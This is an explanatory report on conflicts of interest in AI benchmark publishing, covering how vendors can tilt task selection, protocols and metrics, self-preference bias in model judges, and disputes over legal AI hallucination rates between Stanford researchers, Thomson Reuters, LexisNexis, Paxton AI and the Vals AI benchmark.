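# Conflicts of interest when companies selling AI products publish evaluations of AI reliability

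## What a conflict of interest in an AI evaluation is and where it can act

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does some kind of work. It might check whether a legal research tool cites real cases or count how many bugs an automated code reviewer catches. The usual form is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that several systems can take the same test. Law firms, hospitals and software teams look at benchmark scores when deciding what to buy, since few of them can measure reliability on their own. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores as stand-ins for capabilities that buyers cannot assess directly.

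A conflict of interest is a stake, usually financial, that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result over another. Many published AI evaluation scores come from companies with such a stake. The tester may be the vendor (the company that sells the AI product), an incumbent (an established seller in a market that newer AI products are entering), or a firm whose product corrects AI's mistakes.

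The most careful work on conflicts of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for doctors and medical researchers, describes three elements of a conflict. The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, which for someone testing an AI product is an accurate result. The secondary interest is something else the tester wants, such as revenue, which is usually legitimate. The third element is the conflict itself, the circumstances that create a risk of revenue getting too much weight. A conflict exists whether or not it biases the tester, so pointing one out is a judgment about the situation, not the person. The chapter also cites social science research suggesting that people can be biased by a secondary interest without noticing.

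Financial conflicts get most of the attention, partly because money is easy to count. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also includes political and ideological conflicts, which are harder to identify and contain.

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, rates a conflict as more severe the more the evaluator stands to gain, the longer and closer the tie, and the more discretion the evaluator has. It is less severe where independent reviewers can check the work. Of these factors, discretion probably matters most in AI evaluation. Someone building a benchmark has much more room to favor one result than a researcher who follows a conventional method, because few conventions exist for choosing the questions, the settings or the score.

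### Four relations between tester and tested

The clearest case is a vendor testing its own product, because the vendor benefits from high scores. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the new model's results on about forty benchmarks, including several internal tests that nobody outside OpenAI can run.

A company can also test its rivals. OpenAI's results table includes competitors' models, and on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, tested only other companies' systems. In *IB2*, its employees Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ranked eleven of them, including several from competitors. They do not think leaving out Iterate's products removes the conflict, which they write "cannot be mitigated by design".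 They had developed the test tasks against Iterate's own systems, so the tasks may fit the way those systems work.

A company also has a conflict of interest when it tests for a problem whose remedy it sells, because it gains from bad results. For example, a company that sells security scanners does better business when it counts many flaws in AI-written code. It may have no product in the test, so readers can easily mistake it for a disinterested party.

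In the last relation, an outside evaluator depends on the tested company for money or access. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, discuss Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Its customers included OpenAI and Cohere. Bansal and Maini ran a simulation to test whether such an evaluator could produce a slanted ranking even if everyone acted in good faith. Two language models of similar standing, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the expert staff of two data companies, and each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, had both copies respond to 805 new queries, and asked each "company" to pick the better response. The GPT-4o company preferred the copy trained on its own data by 407 to 396, and the Claude company preferred its own by 489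 to 314. Each evaluator therefore ranked its own client first, even though no questions had leaked and there was no intent to favour anyone. The experts were language models, and human annotators might behave differently. Bansal and Maini also say they do not see the effect in Scale's actual rankings.

Evaluators can depend on a company for access even if it doesn't pay them. Stenstrom and colleagues found that one company hosting a model they tested forbids benchmarking in its public terms, and they withheld the company's name. An evaluator who needs a login, an early version or written permission has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

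### Why a conflict calls for checking

People accused of a conflict often reply that others should judge their work rather than their finances. The National Academies answer that most of those affected cannot judge the work, and that the people who can may be able to do so only after harm has occurred. The reply is stronger for benchmarks than for medical decisions, at least when the tester releases the questions, outputs and scoring code, because a competent outsider can then rerun the test. When the tester releases only a percentage, the tester's financial stake is one of the few pieces of information readers can use to judge the result.

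A conflict of interest does not make a result false. *SemVerBench*, a test of how well models understand the rules that decide which versions of software packages fit together, includes questions proposed by the vendors' own models. Models might do better on questions from their own vendor's models, and *SemVerBench* (2026) reports a check for this. No model did significantly better on such questions, and Google's Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70.0% on them against 83.9% on the others. This is only partly reassuring, because each vendor family had only 60 questions of its own and a ten-point advantage for GPT-4.1 could still have been noise.

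*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a broader check. If AI labs tuned their models to the tests they publicise, or published only flattering scores, models should look more capable on those tests than on others. The estimated difference was 0.12 units on the study's capability scale, which was not statistically significant. The sorting was coarse, because one public report by one lab was enough to class a benchmark as publicised. Still, the result is some evidence against assuming that vendors' numbers are generally worthless.

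### Six choices and how to tilt each one

A tester with a stake in the result seldom needs to falsify anything to get a favorable one. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal AI, identifies six decisions that every benchmark involves: the task, the construction of the test set, the protocol, the measurements, the choice of systems, and transparency. In each of these, the tester can make a defensible choice that also serves its own interests.

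A conflict of interest can first affect the choice of tasks, because a benchmark measures performance only on the tasks it includes. A legal AI product might summarise court opinions well but be poor at working out whether a precedent still stands. Its vendor can publish a summarisation benchmark, report the score accurately, and still leave buyers with the impression that the product is generally competent.

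Constructing the test set means choosing the questions and deciding the ground truth, the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. Guha and colleagues give the case of Paxton AI, a legal AI company that announced accuracy above 94% on what it called the Stanford Hallucination Benchmark. The questions asked whether one court case had explicitly overruled another, and they were so easy that simple programs that only check which words occur in a text score nearly perfectly. Selection can also make equally able models look unequal. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) imagines two models that can each solve half of all tasks. A tester who keeps only the tasks that model A solves and model B fails gets a score of 100% for A and zero for B, even though every question and answer is genuine.

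The protocol covers how the tester runs each system, including the prompt, the settings, the number of attempts, and the software around the model. Google once reported that its Gemini model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, using a non-standard prompting technique. Guha and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored higher under standard conditions.

A newer and larger difference concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, publishes both figures because the first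 compares models through one shared interface and the second shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. OpenAI's launch page leads with 99.9%. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses the changed set-up and reasonably defends it as closer to real use. But the footnote covers only Astra, and the results table puts the 99.9% beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra would still be ahead at 62.7%, but by a smaller margin.

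A tester can lower a rival's score in the same way. Stenstrom and colleagues ran one set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) through three hosting companies and got scores of about 26, 62 and 68. One host accepted at most four images per request, but the test sent thirteen. Another cut off long outputs. The researchers tested each host only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain. A competitor could pick the worst host and report the result under the model's name without saying anything false.

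Evaluators also choose what to measure, and averages can hide the cases that matter most. Guha and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model that detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.77 among patients whose collapsed lung had not yet been treated with a chest drain.

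Evaluations of tools that search for problems often use three measures. Recall is the share of real problems that a tool finds. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two AI reviewers comment on code that contains 50 known bugs, and each correct comment points to a different bug.

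| Invented example | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments made | 200 | 40 |
| Known bugs found, of 50 | 41 | 30 |
| Recall | 82% | 60% |
| Precision | 20.5% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Tool A's seller can truthfully advertise the reviewer that catches the most bugs, and tool B's seller can truthfully claim the highest precision and the highest F1. F1 does not settle which tool is better, because it gives precision and recall equal weight, and a team auditing code for a pacemaker may not want that. A standard variant, F3, treats recall as three times as important as precision, and tool A scores higher on it, 0.63 to 0.61. The scores also depend on the ground truth, which here is the list of known bugs. If 20 of A's 159 unmatched comments turn out to describe real bugs that were missing from the list, A's precision rises to 30.5% and B's recall drops to 43%.

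A tester can also choose whether to score a failed run, such as a crash or an unreadable answer, as zero or leave it out. When Stenstrom and colleagues recalculated their ranking without the failed responses, a different system came first.

Many benchmarks now grade open-ended answers using a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and a model judge, which is an AI model that grades the answers of other AI systems. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges grade their own answers more leniently. On coding problems, where running the code shows whether an answer meets each criterion, most of the twelve judges were more likely to pass their own failing answers than the failing answers of unrelated models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to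 10 points. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias on an instruction-following test but did not remove it.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The answers were not labelled with the names of the models that wrote them, and adding the names weakened the effect slightly, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard.

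These findings are relevant to OpenAI's HealthBench Professional scores. With GPT-5.4 as grader, Astra scored 63.4% and the best Claude model 60.9%. OpenAI says it followed the benchmark's intended procedure, and nobody has shown that this grader favoured Astra. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, the bias varied a lot between judges, and some showed none on HealthBench. But Astra's lead is only 2.5 points, so a grader from another company could plausibly reverse it.

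The choice of systems covers which products are tested and in which versions. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by letting users vote between two anonymous answers. Guha and colleagues report that undisclosed policies let a few preferred companies test many private variants there and publish only the best; the version of Meta's model on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta released. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. If a company enters ten such variants and the scores contain ordinary random error, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above that variant's true level. A simpler way to influence a comparison is to leave competitors out. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison has no figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. The same page does include results where Astra loses, such as Humanity's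 Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Fable 5.1 leads by 65.0% to 57.2%.

Outsiders need to see an evaluation's questions to find its errors, but once the questions are public, developers can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and later scores may reflect memorization. A vendor can therefore justify either publishing or withholding its questions, whichever suits it. Academics found hallucinations (false or unsupported statements presented as fact) in 33% of a Thomson Reuters research tool's answers, and the company replied with an internal error rate of 10%. Without the company's questions, nobody can say why the figures differ. Stenstrom and colleagues also kept their task bank private, and they concede that readers have no way to refute the scores.

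### Who could do the testing instead

Guha and colleagues then ask how four kinds of institution would handle these decisions in the legal market.

| Design choice | Vendors | Law firms and other purchasers | Academics | Governance bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Weak: gain from narrow, favourable tasks | Weak: focus on their own firm's needs | Weak: know little about real use | Strong: mandate to cover broad needs |
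| Construction of the test set | Weak: samples suit their own system | Strong: have real usage data | Weak: know little about real use | Weak: lack technical expertise |
| Protocol | Weak: can pick favourable settings | Strong: test as they would deploy | Strong: rigorous, standard methods | Weak: limited technical capacity |
| Measurements | Weak: prefer flattering averages | Strong: measure what matters in practice | Strong: examine failures too | Weak: struggle to assess legal quality |
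| Choice of systems | Weak: pick systems and versions in their own interest | Weak: cover only what members use | Weak: cannot afford wide coverage | Strong: mandate to cover the market |
| Transparency | Weak: commercial reasons for secrecy | Weak: findings are a competitive asset | Weak: full release invites gaming | Strong: public-interest mandate |

Vendors rate poorly on every row even though they have the most money and technical skill. Guha and colleagues conclude that the institutions with the resources and access for thorough testing have conflicts of interest, while those whose independence people might trust lack the expertise or the funds. They propose a different arrangement for each level of funding: an independent body modelled on the US government's face recognition tests where there is plenty of money, a consortium where there is some, and small research grants where there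 is little.

The table is based on reasoning about incentives, without data, and it describes law, where AI products are unusually hard to evaluate. Grading legal answers takes paid lawyers, and the right answer to a question about eviction can change from one county to the next. Vendors also sell most products only to institutions, so researchers often cannot get an account. In contrast, automated tests can grade much computer code cheaply, and hospitals often have their own technical departments. Academics and buyers in those markets should be able to do more than the table suggests.

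Academics can have commercial ties too. In the paper's competing-interest statement, Christopher Manning, one of its six authors, declares that he advises several companies working with language models and is a partner in the investment firm AIX Ventures. Guha declares past consulting for Snorkel AI and for Casetext, a legal AI company.

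## Westlaw, Lexis+ AI and the Stanford hallucination study

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long held a near-duopoly in American legal research. In late 2023 each began selling an AI tool that answers legal questions in prose and cites supporting cases. Lawyers had reason to be wary, because a New York lawyer had recently faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Both companies therefore advertised their tools as a way to avoid hallucinations. In 2024 researchers from Stanford and Yale tested the tools and found that between a sixth and a third of the responses contained false or unsupported statements.

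### What "hallucination-free" meant

LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" when it launched Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters wrote that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research tool avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025), the study that tested the tools, collected these statements and found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them.

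The companies based their claims on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model uses them to write the answer. The model therefore doesn't have to rely on its training to identify which cases exist. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong case or the model misinterprets the right one.

LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations covered only whether the linked document was real, not whether it supported the answer. The company's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawNext, a legal technology news site, that "linked" means the user can click through to the cited document. A citation without a link is one that LexisNexis could not validate. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case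 that a different judge had decided. This citation was hallucination-free in LexisNexis's sense. The researchers point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be hallucination-free in this sense.

Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" in more than one sense. In a February 2024 LawNext podcast, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". His next sentence, according to the full passage LawNext later printed, was about made-up case names and statutes. But a company press release two months earlier had defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are completely false. A lawyer who read the release and then heard the podcast could easily have concluded that the tool was almost never wrong.

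### How the study worked

Magesh and colleagues preregistered their study, publishing its questions and design before they knew the results, so they could not pick questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. They later reworded a few questions, but leaving those out changes the legal tools' error rates by only one or two percentage points.

The study used 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including bar exam problems and requests to state a well-known rule, such as the four factors of fair use. The answers to another 70 depended on place or time, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed or the law had recently changed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have hit a solar panel.

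The researchers classified each response as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. An accurate response was correct and cited sources that supported it. An incomplete one either failed to answer or gave correct information without citing authority. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, "whether material to the response or not", or cited a source that did not support the point. This strict definition covers much more than invented cases.

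People with legal expertise graded all the responses by hand. To check their work, another grader who had not seen the original grades scored a sample of 48 responses using only the written instructions, and agreed on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77. This is good agreement for legal work, but the graders still disagreed on about one response in seven.

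The study also covered Ask Practical Law AI, a narrower Thomson Reuters product, and GPT-4 without a legal database. The percentages below come from the published counts, and the last column leaves out incomplete responses.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
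| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but for the two Thomson Reuters products, most of that advantage came from leaving questions unanswered or answering without authority. Their complete answers were about as likely to contain an error as GPT-4's. Overall, GPT-4 answered more questions accurately than Westlaw did. Lexis+ AI clearly performed best, but its results were still far from what a lawyer would understand by "hallucination-free".

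Part of the gap in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI comes from the length of their answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and one false statement was enough to count against an answer. If every word carried the same small chance of introducing an error, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would rise from 17% at 219 words to 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%, at 350 words. By this rough estimate, length explains a little over half of the gap. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, but a lawyer has to check all of it.

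The researchers also compared each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved to find the causes of the errors. They attributed 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning and 20% to poor retrieval. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. Westlaw's search had often found relevant material, which the model then misread. In one answer, it cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. Such errors weaken the claim that trusted content prevents hallucinations, because the content itself was fine.

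### Refused access and a second result

The first version of the study appeared in May 2024 without results for Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters sold that tool to law firms but had not made it generally available for research, and the company turned down three requests for access from the Stanford team. The team instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles by the company's lawyers. In the paper, the team disclosed the refusals and described the substitute as a more limited product.

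Critics still objected to the paper. Greg Lambert, chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, reported that the Westlaw tool correctly answered one of the paper's showcase questions, which asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case *Obergefell*. She had not dissented, but Ask Practical Law AI had missed this. Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* endorsed his complaint and asked whether deliberately misleading questions were a sound test. LawNext said the paper had quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" remark without mentioning that he was describing the product it had not tested.

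I think the critics were right about the comparison.

Testing a tool that searches practice guides is not a fair way to judge one that searches case law. The researchers had tried to test the case law tool, but Thomson Reuters prevented them.

In its first reply, Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for this kind of research and that the company was "confident the results will be positive" in a follow-up study of the Westlaw tool. The company and the researchers disagree about when it gave them access to that tool. Emily Colbert, a senior vice president at Thomson Reuters, wrote that it did so in the days before publication, when the researchers offered an advance look at the paper. Magesh and colleagues say they got access after the paper's first release. In both accounts, the company gave access only after the original testing was over.

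The Stanford team tested the Westlaw tool between May 23 and 27, 2024. Its hallucination rate was 33%, nearly twice that of Ask Practical Law AI, which critics had called the wrong product to test. LawNext reported that Westlaw "did not fare well". However, the Westlaw tool also gave accurate responses about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. It attempted far more of the questions, which raised both its accuracy and hallucination rates.

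### How 10% and 33% could both be true

Thomson Reuters then published its own figure, with Dahn writing that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". The tests used hundreds of real-world research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford study found a higher error rate because it included types of question that Westlaw rarely or never receives.

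Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, because with 202 questions the margin of error around Westlaw's 33% is about six or seven points either way. The remaining explanations are the choice of questions and the grading. The published counts allow a partial check of the choice of questions.

| Type of question | Number | Lexis+ AI hallucinated | Westlaw hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 16 (20%) | 27 (34%) |
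| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) |
| False premise | 22 | 4 (18%) | 5 (23%) |
| Factual recall | 30 | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) |

The table contradicts the complaint that trick questions inflated the hallucination rates. Both tools did about as well on false-premise questions as on ordinary research, or slightly better. Leaving out the 22 false-premise questions raises Westlaw's rate from 33% to 34% and keeps that of Lexis+ AI at 17%. The researchers also graded these questions leniently, counting a refusal as correct if it mentioned that no relevant source had turned up. The Ginsburg question, which critics discussed most, was a trial run that the researchers never included in their results.

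Westlaw's lowest hallucination rate on any of the four question types was 17%, so a different mix of them could not bring its overall rate down to 10% either. Customers' questions would have to be easier than Stanford's questions of the same type, and they may well be. Magesh and colleagues made their set difficult on purpose, to test whether RAG had solved the problem as the marketing implied, and they say that it does not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Still, some of the questions were ordinary. On the 20 that asked for a well-established legal rule, Westlaw hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI never.

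Differences in grading could explain much of the rest. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) divides errors into wrong references in otherwise correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and entirely wrong answers. Dahn, the Westlaw executive, considers only the last group to carry much risk and calls it quite rare. Under the Stanford definition, all three are hallucinations. If two thirds of Westlaw's 66 hallucinated responses were otherwise correct, a grader who excused those would report an error rate of 11% on the same answers. Dahn does not say which errors the company counted in its 90% figure.

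He argues that the first two kinds do little harm because a lawyer who reads the cited cases will notice them. That is often true, but Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law, which would leave the reader with no case to check.

Thomson Reuters published an accuracy rate of 90%, and the equivalent Stanford figure is 42%. Comparing 10% with 33% is also a problem because it assumes that every answer outside the company's 90% contained an error, when some may only have been incomplete. The company may also have left unanswered questions out of its calculation.

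Outsiders cannot settle any of this because Thomson Reuters did not release its questions, answers or grading rules. The Stanford team released half of its questions, along with the tools' responses and the grades, and withheld the other half so that future models could not memorize them. Anyone who thinks the Stanford grading was too harsh can regrade the released half. LexisNexis disclosed even less than Thomson Reuters. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Pfeifer said that the company's own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", but gave no number.

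The academics had interests too. Their paper reports no conflicts but discloses Christopher Manning's advisory work for language-model companies. It does not name the companies, so readers cannot tell whether any of them competes with the products in the study. Researchers also benefit from striking results. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicized the study, first announced that legal models hallucinate in "1 out of 6 queries". The announcement's title now refers to "benchmarking queries", which is more accurate because the study did not measure everyday use. Preregistration and the released data make these interests less worrying.

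### Two ways to advertise with Stanford's name

LexisNexis disputed the study's error rate but advertised its ranking. Its marketing page about the study's first version correctly said that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product, but that product was Ask Practical Law AI, not Westlaw's AI research tool. LexisNexis acknowledged that the researchers could not make a direct comparison, and blamed this on its rival's "two fragmented products". When the study later tested Westlaw's tool, Lexis+ AI still won, by 65% to 42%, but its accuracy rate was only about one and a half times its rival's, roughly half the ratio LexisNexis had advertised.

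In July 2024, Paxton AI announced "94%+ accuracy on Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton Hits 94% Accuracy On Stanford GenAI Benchmark* (2024) described this and similar announcements as a response to the fallout from the Stanford study. The test Paxton took was built from an older dataset of mostly short factual questions, such as whether a case exists or which court heard it. A reader could easily have mistaken it for the test on which Westlaw did badly.

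Paxton AI explained its method in some detail. It sampled 1,600 questions, 200 for each of eight tasks. The public dataset lacked the six hardest tasks its creators had described, and Paxton dropped three of the eleven it did contain, saying they did not fit its system and data well. Paxton's system answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, got 5.3% wrong and abstained on 11.4%. Paxton excluded the abstentions when it calculated "accuracy", which gave an average of 93.82%, then rounded this up and added a plus sign in the headline.

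The Stanford study shows that such a number is a poor measure of performance in legal research. On its 30 factual-recall questions, Lexis+ AI gave 15 accurate responses, one hallucinated response and 14 incomplete ones. Leaving out the incomplete ones, as Paxton's formula does, gives Lexis+ AI a score of 94% as well, even though it was accurate on 65% of the full set.

Paxton AI had made a separate 94% claim shortly before, for a tool that checks whether a case is still good law. It said it had tested this tool on the "Stanford Casehold dataset of 2,400 examples". The real CaseHOLD has about 53,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, on which a law student scored 94%. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) introduced CaseHOLD and compared it with two easier datasets. Paxton's 2,400 examples match one of those, a collection of sentences from Casetext. The task is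 to distinguish sentences that overrule an earlier case from randomly picked ones, and judges who overrule a case usually say so explicitly.

Simple word-counting programs nearly solve this test. Guha and colleagues direct that criticism at Paxton's headline hallucination claim, but the company's own pages show that the criticism applies to the earlier claim. The weaknesses of the hallucination claim are its easy questions and its treatment of abstentions. Paxton published enough detail for a careful reader to find them, but few buyers will have looked. A March 2026 copy of Paxton AI's *The Leading AI Solution for Attorneys* still advertises "94% Accuracy on Stanford Hallucination Benchmark" with none of that detail beside the number.

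### How the promises changed

Vendors gradually promised less. The 2026 LLRX article *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* used archived web pages to compare old and new wording. A LexisNexis post was once titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". The page at the same address now describes the citations as "Trustworthy", and the opening paragraph with the original promise is gone. The Australian version kept the old text.

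On its page about the Stanford study, LexisNexis quotes its own launch announcement as promising "authority-backed linked legal citations", but the announcement had said "hallucination-free" rather than "authority-backed". Further down the page, the company still promises that all linked citations are hallucination-free.

Thomson Reuters went from claiming to avoid hallucinations to claiming to reduce them, and told users to verify everything. This was a smaller change, since its early marketing had already advised lawyers to check sources. vLex, another legal research company, replaced a passage on "safeguarding against hallucination" with the motto "trust but verify". The LLRX article found little sign that Harvey, a newer legal AI company, had ever promised hallucination-free output. Its author had expected a general pattern of bold promises followed by retreat, but concluded that the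 main vendors had been somewhat more cautious, though most had still overclaimed.

The timing is consistent with the study having pushed vendors into more careful language, but doesn't prove it, because courts were also sanctioning lawyers over AI errors throughout this period. One of those lawyers quoted LexisNexis's promise in his defense but had to pay $3,500. The archived pages also don't include what sales staff said in person. Another lawyer told a court that the vendor Eve had assured his firm in training sessions that it had safeguards to minimize hallucinations.

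### What the numbers are worth now

The study's error rates are out of date. They describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool before the first version of the paper came out. Both companies have since released new assistants built on newer models. The LLRX article calls it foolish to cite the old rates against vendors in 2026, which is right as far as current accuracy is concerned.

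The errors have not disappeared. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments, which a promise of real, linked citations would not have covered. But one brief cannot provide an error rate, and the lawyer's failure to check it was part of the problem.

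Only a new independent test of the current products could provide a current hallucination rate. In a paper accepted in October 2025 and published in July 2026, Guha and colleagues still report that little public information exists on how often the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools hallucinate or decline to answer. Thomson Reuters said in 2024 that it wanted third-party evaluation, and proposed a consortium with the Stanford team to build shared benchmarks. Dahn wrote that by August of that year the company was taking part in two such efforts. He predicted that they would show errors in every product.

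## Legal benchmarks that vendors can leave or write themselves

In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published the kind of third-party evaluation Thomson Reuters had asked for. The Vals Legal AI Report compared four legal AI products with human lawyers. Every vendor had agreed to take part, so Vals could test products that outside researchers struggle to access. But under the terms of participation, each vendor could also decide which of its results to make public.

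### Seven tasks and five withdrawn entries

Eight law firms, including Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips, supplied the questions and reference answers. The questions covered seven tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about a document, summarizing, redlining (amending a contract or explaining someone else's amendments), analyzing court transcripts, building chronologies, and researching company filings in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. An AI model checked each response against the law firm's answer, one required element at a time. On most tasks, the score was the share of these checks that the response passed.

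For the human baseline, the outsourcing company Cognia Law found "average" independent lawyers, who worked without generative AI and did not know they were part of a study. They tended to write short answers, which lowered their scores under this kind of scoring. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, the lawyers correctly said yes but, unlike all the AI tools, did not mention that a cure period sometimes applied. Nobody had told the lawyers whether to include that detail, and a partner might have wanted it or might have been happy with the short answer.

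| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey Assistant | Oliver (Vecflow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Document questions | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarization | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | not entered | 53.6% | 65.0% | not entered |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7% | not entered | 64.8% | 77.8% | not entered |
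| Chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | withdrew | 80.2% | 66.9% |
| EDGAR research | 70.1% | not entered | not entered | withdrew | 55.2% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Harvey's four-point lead over the lawyers in data extraction is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 4.5 points. The report also gives two scores for Harvey's redlining, 65.0% in its table and 59.4% in its text. The lower score is probably right, because 41 of the task's 69 checks is 59.4%, and no whole number of checks gives 65.0%. Harvey ranks second to the lawyers with either score.

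Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw from any task, or from the whole study, until publication. Harvey withdrew from EDGAR research and vLex from chronologies. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from data extraction, document questions and summarization after Vals had written the report. Altogether, vendors withdrew five of their 25 entries.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the analysis of its product "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*). This may well be true, since legal AI products change quickly. But the same would apply to any vendor that had released an upgrade, and Vals could have dealt with it by printing the version number next to the score.

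The gaps in the table make the overall result hard to interpret. Vals called Harvey Assistant the strongest product in the study because it came first among the AI tools on five tasks, but it had only one AI competitor on two of them. On the four tasks that both Harvey and CoCounsel entered, Harvey averaged 80.6% and CoCounsel 79.5%. Law360 ran the headline *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. LexisNexis owns Law360, so the outlet had a conflict of interest, but it covered a rival generously and reported its owner's withdrawal.

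Oliver was the only product left in the EDGAR research task. It scored 15 points below the lawyers, yet Vals called it the best-performing product on the task and took its continued participation as a sign that its "agentic workflows" mattered. The results can't show whether they did without a score from another product for comparison.

### The market leaders stay out of legal research

Vals AI had planned to include legal research in the first report but moved it to a separate study. That study, *VLAIR* (October 2025), tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 research questions written by law firms. Vals later dropped one question because of an error in its wording.

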